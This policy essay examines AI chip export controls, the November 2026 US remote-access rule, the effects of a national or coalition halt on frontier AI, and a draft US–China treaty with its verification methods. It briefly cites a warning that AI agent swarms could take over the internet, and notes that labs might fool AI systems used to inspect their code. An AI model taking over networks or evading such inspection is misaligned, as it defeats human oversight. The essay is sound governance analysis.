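Huawei is China's main alternative to Nvidia, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. If both companies keep to their published plans, Nvidia's best chip will be about 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027.

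Memory is now the main bottleneck. Without foreign high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028, according to Epoch AI. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold a year, Huawei's could grow by half over two years and still drop from 4 per cent of Nvidia's to 1 per cent.

The controls on equipment also make mass production more expensive for Chinese chip factories. The software for Chinese chips has more bugs and poorer documentation than Nvidia's, so Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for some years when they can get them. Chinese engineers have partly compensated by getting more work out of each chip, for example by processing many users' requests together.

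### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended its controls to computing that companies rent. The rule took effect three days later. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule's purpose was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the site will provide a large amount of computing to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers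 it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

and the limit is equal to about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, these chips would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. A Chinese company could still rent enough for ordinary business under this limit, but not for a frontier training run. Linked data centres count as one.

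The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. A foreign data centre that starts to provide this much computing to a Chinese company needs an American licence even if it buys no new chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. The United States cannot switch these chips off, but it can refuse to supply the owner with more. This is a serious threat to a growing cloud company, because its present chips will soon be a small part of what it needs.

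Much of the enforcement falls to exporters, who must find out how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't tell them, the government will presume that the exporters knew about any forbidden use, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content.

A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report their shipments monthly, so American cloud companies can expand in these countries more easily than their local competitors. According to Holland & Knight, the United Arab Emirates also needs licences, except for transactions between approved entities. Foundries now also need a licence to deliver certain chips unless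 the American government has approved or authorised the designer. This could immediately disrupt designers in Israel, a close American ally.

The same rule formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which officials had never enforced. The repeal removed a control on the export of model weights, though the department had restricted two Anthropic models by direct order in June.

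Lawyers expect disputes over whether past rentals were legal. The bureau maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited renting Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), this position will probably surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the bureau's claims contestable. The interim rule is too new for anyone to measure its results. Before it appeared, Chinese AI companies were trying to secure computing capacity abroad, and Nvidia was lobbying against the rule, arguing that it would backfire on the United States (The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in to its* (2026)).

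### What host states could do

A host state can enter a data centre and cut off the electricity to chips already installed there, which no supplier can do. It can also refuse planning permission for new data centres. Singapore stopped approving them from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much land and electricity. Much of the construction moved across the border to Johor in Malaysia, which is now one of the region's largest centres of AI computing.

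Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit under its Strategic Trade Act of 2010 to export American AI chips or move them through the country (Mondaq's *Post-Recission*). The rule helps keep chips from leaving Malaysia but does not restrict who uses them there. In November 2026, the trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). With those records, Malaysia could find large training runs much more easily than the Chinese or American government could. But it has little wish to drive customers away. Alibaba's cloud business alone runs six data centres in the country.

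Singapore can control exports under its Strategic Goods (Control) Act, and it can prosecute people who deceive suppliers. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying about where servers would end up. The United Arab Emirates passed a law on sensitive exports in 2021, and its rulers can give direct orders to G42, the company behind the Abu Dhabi campus. G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in 2024.

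These states could close the data centres on their territory, but they have trouble defying the United States while they want more American chips. Under the November rule, American officials reviewing licences will consider how well a country controls its own exports. They may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Huawei is not yet a strong alternative. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to use 3,000 Huawei AI chips, but her office soon withdrew the statement.

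### Could a few suppliers halt everyone?

If the suppliers acted together, they could stop most of the growth in computing power in any country that can't make its own advanced chips. This would severely constrain research there but not halt it, because work could continue on the chips the country already has.

A simple model shows the difference. In it, a country's stock of AI chips would normally grow 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as Epoch AI finds that chip sales have grown, but suppliers cut the country off completely and a tenth of its chips fail each year. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, the slowest rate in the range that Barnett cites. The first row shows the day of the cut-off, and all other figures are multiples of the values on that day.

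| Years after the cut-off | Chips left | Chips with normal supply | What the remaining chips can do with better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 15.6 | 19.7 |

After two years the country has about an eighth of the chips it would otherwise have had, and has probably fallen far behind its rivals. But it can still train models that would once have needed seven times its original stock. This calculation may overstate the country's progress, since researchers with fewer chips can test fewer ideas and may find better algorithms more slowly. It also understates the country's chip supply, because some chips get past real controls.

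Controlling the supply of chips works better for keeping a rival behind than for keeping AI below a dangerous level. If the leading country has already reached that level, a rival two or three years behind may reach it later with fewer chips.

The controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. In 2024 China set up a state fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for semiconductors. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which had not yet produced a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. China had wanted to make its own chips long before the October 2022 controls, but the controls gave Chinese companies that had preferred foreign chips a reason to support that goal.

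How much the suppliers' advantage matters depends on how long they need it to last. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that export controls should therefore stay. The production figures support him for the next few years. They are much weaker evidence about the mid-2030s, when China might have its own lithography machines and memory, which would leave the suppliers with nothing to withhold.

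China can also withhold supplies. It dominates the production of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many electronic products. In 2025 it cut off exports of rare earths and magnets to the United States. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the United States had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to regain access to them, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. That autumn, shortly after the United States extended its export controls to affiliates of restricted buyers, China announced wider restrictions. After Trump met Xi in South Korea, both governments suspended their measures, the American one until 9 November 2026 (Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025)).

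Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain, so China would probably lose more from a complete break in trade. But the American government, which was trying to preserve a commercial and military lead, gave in within months when China restricted magnet exports. To enforce a halt to AI research, it would have to withstand the same pressure for years.

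## What one country's halt achieves while competitors continue

Opponents of a national halt to AI research usually argue that competitors abroad would make it pointless. Their argument has three premises:

1. If one country halted, at least one competitor would continue.
2. The competitor would reach the level at which the first country stopped, and then go beyond it.
3. It would do so too soon for the delay to be of any use.

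If all three are true, the country gives up its lead without making anyone safer. Brookings argued along these lines in 2023, and added that a country at the forefront can use what it learns to identify and reduce the risks. President Trump made a similar argument in September 2026, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

### Would a competitor continue?

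If the United States halted, China would almost certainly continue, at least at first. Chinese diplomats have not committed the country to a slowdown, and its leaders rely on AI in their plans for economic growth. If China halted, the United States would probably continue too. Vice President J.D. Vance told an international summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) describes the United States as publicly committed to winning a race.

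A competitor could continue AI research, however, without trying to build the most capable system possible. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental work. If he is right, Beijing might see little reason to spend money on gaining a lead over American companies that had stopped. But Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said AGI is his company's goal, and officials have not told him to give it up.

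### What followers learn from the leader

A country behind the frontier advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of methods and capabilities from leading developers to others. Chinese developers read American papers and study American products. Some also use distillation, training a model on another model's answers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of accounts to hold millions of exchanges with Claude for this purpose. The American think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers improve faster this way than they would alone, and that once one developer has done so, others can distil from its model.

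Knowing that something is possible also helps others reproduce it. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little information was public.

Nobody knows how much of China's progress comes from diffusion. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* points out that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the American ones since early 2025, and takes this as a sign of copying. That is weak evidence, because the gap would also stay the same if both countries improved at the same rate. China's embassy has called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded, according to Heffernan.

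Lawfare argues that a leader's progress speeds up followers if they learn from it. If so, followers should slow down when the leader stops. They could still learn from the models and papers it had already released, but would have less left to learn as they approached its level. Learning from the leader can also help a follower overtake it. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to take the lead.

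### From a lead to a catch-up time

The simplest estimate of how long China would take to catch up after an American halt is its current lag. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute write that an American pause "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They use the estimate to argue that a halt must cover every country. The Institute for Progress puts the American lead at about eight months, which it attributes to roughly ten times as much computing power. Epoch AI puts the average lead at seven months. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3 was about six months behind in cyber capabilities. Kimi K3 was probably the most capable Chinese model when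 Moonshot released it in July 2026.

These figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. If China has been relying on diffusion, it would take longer than that to catch up with a leader that had stopped. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, derives an equation for the time it would need:

*T* = ln(1 + *δG* / *a*) / *δ*

*T* is the number of months until the follower catches up, and *G* is the gap in capability when the leader halts. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap, *a*, each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share, *δ*, of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap shrinks.

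For example, let the gap be 100 points, and let the follower gain 3.4 points a month from its own research and 13.3 per cent of the remaining gap from diffusion. It starts at 16.7 points a month, a speed that would close the gap in six months. But after six months it is still 31 points behind and gains only about four points a month from diffusion. By the equation, it catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + 13.3 / 3.4) / 0.133 ≈ 12 months

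In Gan's main case, a six-month lead gives the leader 12 months. He took both figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked backwards from them to find that diffusion would have to provide about 80 per cent of the follower's progress. The share would be 94 per cent with a four-month lead and 58 per cent with an eight-month lead.

The equation is more useful for showing how much the result depends on that share. The table applies it to the average lead of seven months reported by Epoch AI. The last column shows how much later the world would reach the level American developers would otherwise have reached seven months after the halt.

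| Share of China's progress from diffusion | Months to match the halted leader | Months to advance as far again | Delay at the frontier, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Half | 10 | 14 | 17 |
| Four-fifths | 14 | 35 | 42 |

If China's progress depends partly on American research, a US halt would delay AI development by more than the US lead, because China would have nobody to learn from after catching up. People who say that a halt would gain only six months are therefore assuming that China gets little help from American research, though many opponents of a halt also say that China depends on copying.

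The longer delays in the table are probably overestimates, because they are based on China's own research never speeding up. China's stock of chips is growing, and better models help with research. Customers who could no longer buy improved American models might also pay Chinese companies to develop better ones. China would probably reach and pass the frontier, though this might take well over a year.

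### Would the extra months make anyone safer?

The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Gan simulated this too, covering the period from when AI can automate the engineering work in AI research to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes the leader 18 months. Following the AI Futures Project, he assumed that a leader with no rival would have a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe at that speed. Because of this assumption, his results in the table below show what a pause could change but are not forecasts.

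| What the leader does while the follower races | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if the danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races too | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and spends the time on safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Never pauses, but uses 5% of its compute to improve AI and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |

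In this simulation, a pause achieves little unless it includes safety research. Even then, it achieves a great deal only if the leader restarts in time to finish first and can then prevent a catastrophe in the other country. Gan calls this last ability a substantive assumption, and it is doubtful. Without it, even the best pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent.

The timing of a slowdown also matters. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rose from 80 to 97 per cent when the leader slowed just enough to stay below a monthly risk limit. Most of the delay came near the end, when the leader's systems were most dangerous and the follower could catch up.

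Even without such scenarios, delay could give defenders more time to repair software. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese organisations to have a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. As of August, that left the United States about four months to repair the software that such a model could attack. During a halt to training, defenders could still use existing models to find the flaws.

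Brookings objected that companies could not plan around a short halt. As a six-month moratorium neared its end, some people would want to extend it, others to lift it and others to replace it. A government could reduce this problem by deciding at the start what the halt was for and what would end it.

### If only the United States halts

An American halt would stop the most advanced AI models from improving, because American companies make them. The country would keep most of the world's AI chips, and its companies could earn money by running existing models during the halt. It could therefore restart from a strong position, at least in the first year.

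It could also slow China's progress. In Gan's simulation, halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5. The Institute for Progress recommends both kinds of measure for other reasons. It cites an industry estimate that preventing distillation could add about seven months to the American lead, and thinks all its proposals together might extend it to more than two years.

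The leading country might be able to slow its research and still keep its lead. Gan calculates that the leader could stay ahead indefinitely while using only about 1 per cent of its compute to improve its models. This result depends on his estimate that, at equal capability, the follower's own research would be about an eighth as fast as the leader's at full speed. If Chinese researchers are better than he estimates, the leader would have to use more of its compute to stay ahead.

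Other countries would also continue. The Japanese company Sakana AI offers Fugu Ultra, which passes tasks between publicly available models. According to Axios, Sakana claims that Fugu Ultra performs about as well as Mythos. Products like this could continue to improve for some time without new American models, as developers found better ways to combine the old ones.

### If only China halts

A Chinese halt would barely delay the frontier, because American developers are already ahead and learn less from China than China learns from them. It would have more effect on models that anyone can download. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, which, according to Epoch AI, have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. If these companies stopped, criminals and small states would probably have to wait longer for capabilities that American companies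 keep behind safeguards.

A Chinese halt would also weaken the main argument against an American slowdown. The United States would gain a month of lead for every month that China waited, and could use some of that time for safety, but it might not. Trump has said that the United States leads China and that he wants to keep that lead, and Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in developing AI. A Chinese leader would have to expect the Americans to go further ahead.

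### If only the European Union halts

A European halt would stop developers who are well behind the leaders. In May 2025 the French model Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while OpenAI's o3, released three weeks earlier, scored 146.8. The blogger scaling01 leaves Europe out of a comparison of leading countries, saying that it has the money and talent to compete but has shown no serious interest in doing so.

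The premises about competitors are clearly true for Europe. If European governments halted research, they would give up their chance of catching up in return for a delay of perhaps a few weeks. They would also have fewer people who understood frontier models well enough to regulate them.

### Where companies, staff and chips would go

No country has banned frontier AI research, so the best evidence on relocation comes from other fields. In 2001, as the American government restricted funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, the biologist Roger Pedersen left California for Cambridge, England. California voters later approved $3 billion for stem cell research, so other scientists could get government support without leaving the country. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina because many Europeans opposed genetically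 modified crops.

AI researchers could leave faster than biologists, because they need no specimens and can copy a model's weights to another country in hours. Chips take longer to move, and a new site needs a building and a large electricity supply. Governments can also influence where researchers go. According to crypto.news, Stanford's *AI Index* attributes the recent fall in the number of AI researchers entering the United States partly to visa restrictions.

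If their government halted AI research, American companies would find it harder than companies from other countries to continue abroad. The rest of the world has less than half as much AI compute as the United States, and other customers are already using most of it. The US government could also restrict what its citizens do abroad, as it has done for Americans who help Chinese chipmakers.

Chinese companies already work abroad. According to the Institute for Progress, the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips rented through cloud services in Thailand. If this is true, a halt that applied only on Chinese territory would not have stopped the training of China's best model.

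European researchers could leave most easily, but most would probably go to the United States, which is already ahead. Emigrants would matter more if they joined the country that was catching up. In the earlier example, if they raised the follower's own research speed by half, it would catch up in 9.7 months instead of 12. Few Americans are likely to move to China, but Chinese researchers working in the United States might return if their laboratories closed.

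### How a race affects safety

Competition affects how carefully the remaining developers work, so a halt in one country can make AI development somewhat more or less safe. The argument from competitors leaves this out by treating safety as all-or-nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the effect of competition on developers' care.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone equally. Teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which is measured by their enmity, *e*. Enmity is 0 if they are just as happy with a rival's safe victory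 as with their own, and 1 if they consider a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any capability, even its own, each one chooses

*s* = *μ* / (*ne*)

up to a maximum of 1. If all capabilities are public, only the leader's margin over the second team, *Δ*, matters, and the leader chooses

*s* = *Δ* / *e*

again up to 1. The table gives the average chance of disaster when *μ* and *e* are both 1.

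| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

More competitors raise the danger because a team benefits from its own precautions only if it wins. With five teams, it wins one time in five and so has less reason to be careful. Information also raises the danger because teams that know they are close cut their precautions to get ahead. A leader that knows it is far ahead can be more careful, but in these examples that does not offset the added danger from close races.

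In the model, one team's withdrawal can reduce the danger even if the others keep racing. When three teams know one another's capabilities, the average danger falls from 75 to 50 per cent if the second team withdraws, because the leader then has a wider margin. It stays at 75 per cent if the leader or the last team withdraws. By this reasoning, a Chinese halt could make American developers more careful even though it would not slow them directly.

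Companies compete to develop AI, as do countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete with one another after a Chinese halt, and several Chinese companies would still compete after an American one. A national halt would reduce competitive pressure much more if it left one cautious developer in the lead than if it left five evenly matched developers.

The model also implies that a team without rivals would take every precaution and cause no disaster. Scher and colleagues would disagree, because they think nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. If they are right, reducing the number of competitors would help only by giving researchers more time.

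### Reasons for and against going first

Some opponents of a halt would reject it even if China and every other competitor joined. Trump has called the fears about AI "a hoax", and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, considers the risks overblown. If they are right, a halt would deprive the world of better drugs and diagnoses, two benefits Brookings expects from AI, without preventing any harm.

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, wrote in September 2026 that companies frightened by their own unreleased models should slow down without asking anyone's permission. He suspects them of wanting rules that would protect them from newer rivals, and notes that they could be liable if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. His advice works for a company that would lose little by slowing down, but one that expects to lose its customers to a less careful rival has a real reason to want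 a common rule.

In his appeal for a slower pace that month, Dario Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI could coordinate swarms of agents capable of taking over the internet. He argued that voluntary action by one company would not be enough, and called for common standards among democracies and negotiations with authoritarian powers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wants the United States and China to pause together, according to Semafor. The Institute for Progress opposes broad bans, such as one on new data centres. It would instead set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research, and encourage companies that crossed them to move staff and chips to safety work or useful applications.

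None of these proposals requires a country to halt alone, but one country's halt can help bring about a joint one. A government that stops its own richest companies shows more convincingly than it could with speeches that it takes the danger seriously. A competitor that had dismissed the warnings as a trick might then reconsider, or it might see a chance to pull ahead.

When one country has halted a weapons programme, its rivals have sometimes continued and sometimes agreed to stop. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1985 but resumed in 1987 after the United States continued testing. President Nixon unilaterally gave up biological weapons in 1969, and within three years the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning them, although the Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme.

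## Which group of states would be enough

If one country halts AI research, its competitors can continue, so the effect of a halt depends on which other countries join. Most governments could stay out without making any difference because they have almost no AI chips, but one well-equipped government that stayed out could undo the efforts of all the others.

### What kind of problem a halt is

Global public goods benefit every country, whether or not it helps to provide them. Economist Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) classifies them by whose effort decides the result. Some depend on the best single effort. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, one country with a good enough rocket could save everyone. Others depend on the weakest link. Smallpox could have returned from any country where it survived, so the world was safe only after Somalia, the last country with natural cases, stopped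 its spread in 1977. Goods of mutual restraint depend on states agreeing not to do something, such as test nuclear weapons.

A halt to AI research depends mainly on mutual restraint. Each state might welcome a halt by everyone but prefer to continue while the others stopped. A halt also resembles smallpox eradication, because a single holdout that built a dangerous system could harm every country. Smallpox could survive in even the poorest country, but training a frontier model requires chips, electricity and skilled researchers. A sufficient coalition therefore has to include the states that have these resources and keep other states from acquiring them.

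People who want the United States to win the AI race treat safety as a best-effort good. If the first country to build very powerful AI could use it to prevent disasters everywhere, one careful leader would be enough. In Gan's simulations, most of the benefit of a pause by the leader depended on this assumption.

### How much computing power can stay outside

A coalition with 99.5 per cent of the world's AI chips sounds complete. But the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the other 0.5 per cent would be 100,000 chips. Suppose that one holdout has all of them and uses 40 per cent of their maximum speed of about 10^15 operations per second. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest known runs of 2025, would then take

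*t* = 5 × 10^26 / (100,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 12.5 million seconds

or about 145 days. If the same chips belonged to 1,000 owners with 100 each, and the owners could not train together, each would need almost 400 years. The share of chips that a coalition covers therefore matters less than how many of the rest one holdout controls. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. For this reason they would have governments track down chips already sold, even though new ones will soon outnumber them.

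The table applies the calculation to coalitions of different sizes. It assumes that each holdout puts a tenth of its chips into one run and needs the rest for experiments and customers. The figures for China and Europe use their shares of the world's compute, about 10 and 5 per cent. The last two holdouts are hypothetical.

| Who halts | Largest holdout | Chips in the run | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
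|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China, with 2 million chips | 200,000 | 72 days |
| United States and China | Europe, with 1 million | 100,000 | 145 days |
| United States, China and Europe | A state with 200,000 | 20,000 | 2 years |
| The same, with chip suppliers and host states | A state with 20,000 | 2,000 | 20 years |

These times are rough estimates. China can also use chips outside its territory, and European states might not act together. A holdout could finish in a tenth of the time by putting all its chips into the run, so the state with 200,000 chips would need only 72 days. But producing a good model also takes experienced researchers, and a country without them could waste several runs first.

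The calculation also leaves out growth. If the state with 200,000 chips could increase its stock as fast as the world's has grown, about 2.5-fold a year, it would have a million in 21 months. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed each year to a third of the previous year's level, it would have the equivalent of a million in about ten months. Chip suppliers can prevent the growth in hardware, and host states can stop a holdout from renting chips instead.

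On these assumptions, the United States and China are both necessary, but they also need the chip suppliers (Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands) and the states with large data centres, including those in Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia. That makes perhaps 15 governments, if the European Union counts as one. The United States could have many of the chips in foreign data centres switched off without the host governments' help, because American companies own them and would have to obey an American order. A host government that wanted to continue could seize the chips, but it would then have trouble getting spare parts and new chips.

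### A draft agreement with two countries at its centre

The most detailed proposal for such a coalition is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. The council could act only when both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the system day to day. Other states would join as ordinary parties, and the council could admit more members.

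The draft sets limits on training by the number of operations.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, apart from exceptions such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

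Many existing models exceed the upper limit. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The limit is low to leave a margin for better algorithms and for uncertainty about how much training would produce a dangerous model. Companies could keep offering the models they already had. For training runs between the two limits, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and use only methods on an approved list.

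Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. At full speed, they would take about a week to reach the lower training limit of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the higher limit of 10^24. At a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed, a hidden cluster just below the size limit would need five years to reach the higher limit. A declared site with 100,000 chips could reach it in seven hours, so inspectors at large sites would need to stop a forbidden run almost as soon as it began.

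States would have 120 days to find their larger clusters, move them to declared sites and register them. They would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement. If one of those states tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the work by other means. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, included a milder version of this threat. It banned trade in those chemicals with non-members, and nearly every country eventually joined.

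Scher and colleagues think that an agreement between the United States and China without wider enforcement would probably last only until the next country caught up, "likely in a couple of years". The result above for a holdout that can keep buying chips is similar, though both depend on recent trends. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join once the two powers agree. Many governments would find it hard to refuse both, but being asked to accept rules that only the United States and China can change might cause resentment, especially in India and Europe.

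Taiwan is a special difficulty because it makes most of the world's advanced chips but China does not recognise it as a state. One proposal is to copy the approach Taiwan already follows for nuclear controls. It is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but says it follows the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors through an arrangement with the United States.

The paper proposing the draft acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers. It also says that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to the draft.

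### Checking what researchers do

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limits on compute less effective. Each government would have to convince the others that its researchers had stopped. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods that could help, some of them not yet ready for use.

Inspectors would have the most options at known laboratories. They could have permanent offices there, as American nuclear regulators have had at every power plant since 1978. AI systems could search a laboratory's code for forbidden work and report only violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors could also test new models and investigate any that seemed too capable to have been built with approved methods. Each of these checks has weaknesses. For example, a laboratory might show inspectors the wrong code or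 fool the AI that reads it.

Small-scale research is far harder to check. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s. He knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so a similar share of future advances could begin on them. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers need bigger tests to find the useful ones, and those tests would be easier to detect.

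Governments could also monitor the people who can advance frontier AI. Scher thinks there are thousands or tens of thousands of them. Inspectors could interview them, with an official from their own country present, and governments could offer money and asylum to anyone who revealed a secret project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

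AI systems may replace human researchers as the main difficulty. If they do most AI research by the time an agreement begins, a government could secretly run many copies of them without hiring anyone who might reveal the work. Scher points out that intrusive monitoring of AI systems would at least raise fewer objections than intrusive monitoring of people.

### Secret state programmes

A company that breaks the rules has to hide from its own government, whereas a secret state programme has its government's help and can last for years, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did.

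The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and the treaty took effect in 1975. But from 1973 it secretly expanded its weapons programme through Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to make medicines and vaccines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and several prominent Western scientists found this explanation plausible. Western governments got clear evidence of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

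This is alarming, because a secret AI project might need hundreds of people instead of tens of thousands. The Soviet employees also had good reasons to keep quiet, since they could lose their freedom for talking and had little chance of leaving the country. Neither American nor Chinese officials could rely on a defector like Pasechnik coming forward from the other country within a year or two.

But the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet case shows only what happened under a ban without verification. Iraq is a better test of inspections. In the 1980s international inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites, but missed a weapons programme that was partly located at one of them. Governments discovered the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War, and then gave inspectors more power to look for undeclared work. The Chemical Weapons Convention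 went further by letting any member demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, though no country has ever used this right.

A large secret AI project would be easier to find than either programme because of its power supply, so an agreement could probably prevent large secret training runs for some time. It could offer much less assurance against secret research on algorithms, which might eventually make even a small site dangerous.

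### Why time runs out on an agreement

Even good inspections take time to find a violation. Gan asks how much time two rivals would have, and whether it would be enough to make both comply.

In his game, a leading country and a follower agree to pause and pay for monitoring. Each can comply or secretly advance. If the other country discovers a secret advance in time, it restarts its own research and the race resumes. If it finds out too late, the cheat gets away with its advantage. Gan gives these results illustrative values for each country:

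- 3.2 for advancing secretly without being caught in time
- 2.5 if both pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 for pausing while the other advances

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5. Let *m* be the average number of discoveries a month that monitoring would make if someone were cheating, and *w* the months available to respond. The chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Compliance is at least as good as cheating if

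*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / *w* ≈ 0.383 / *w*

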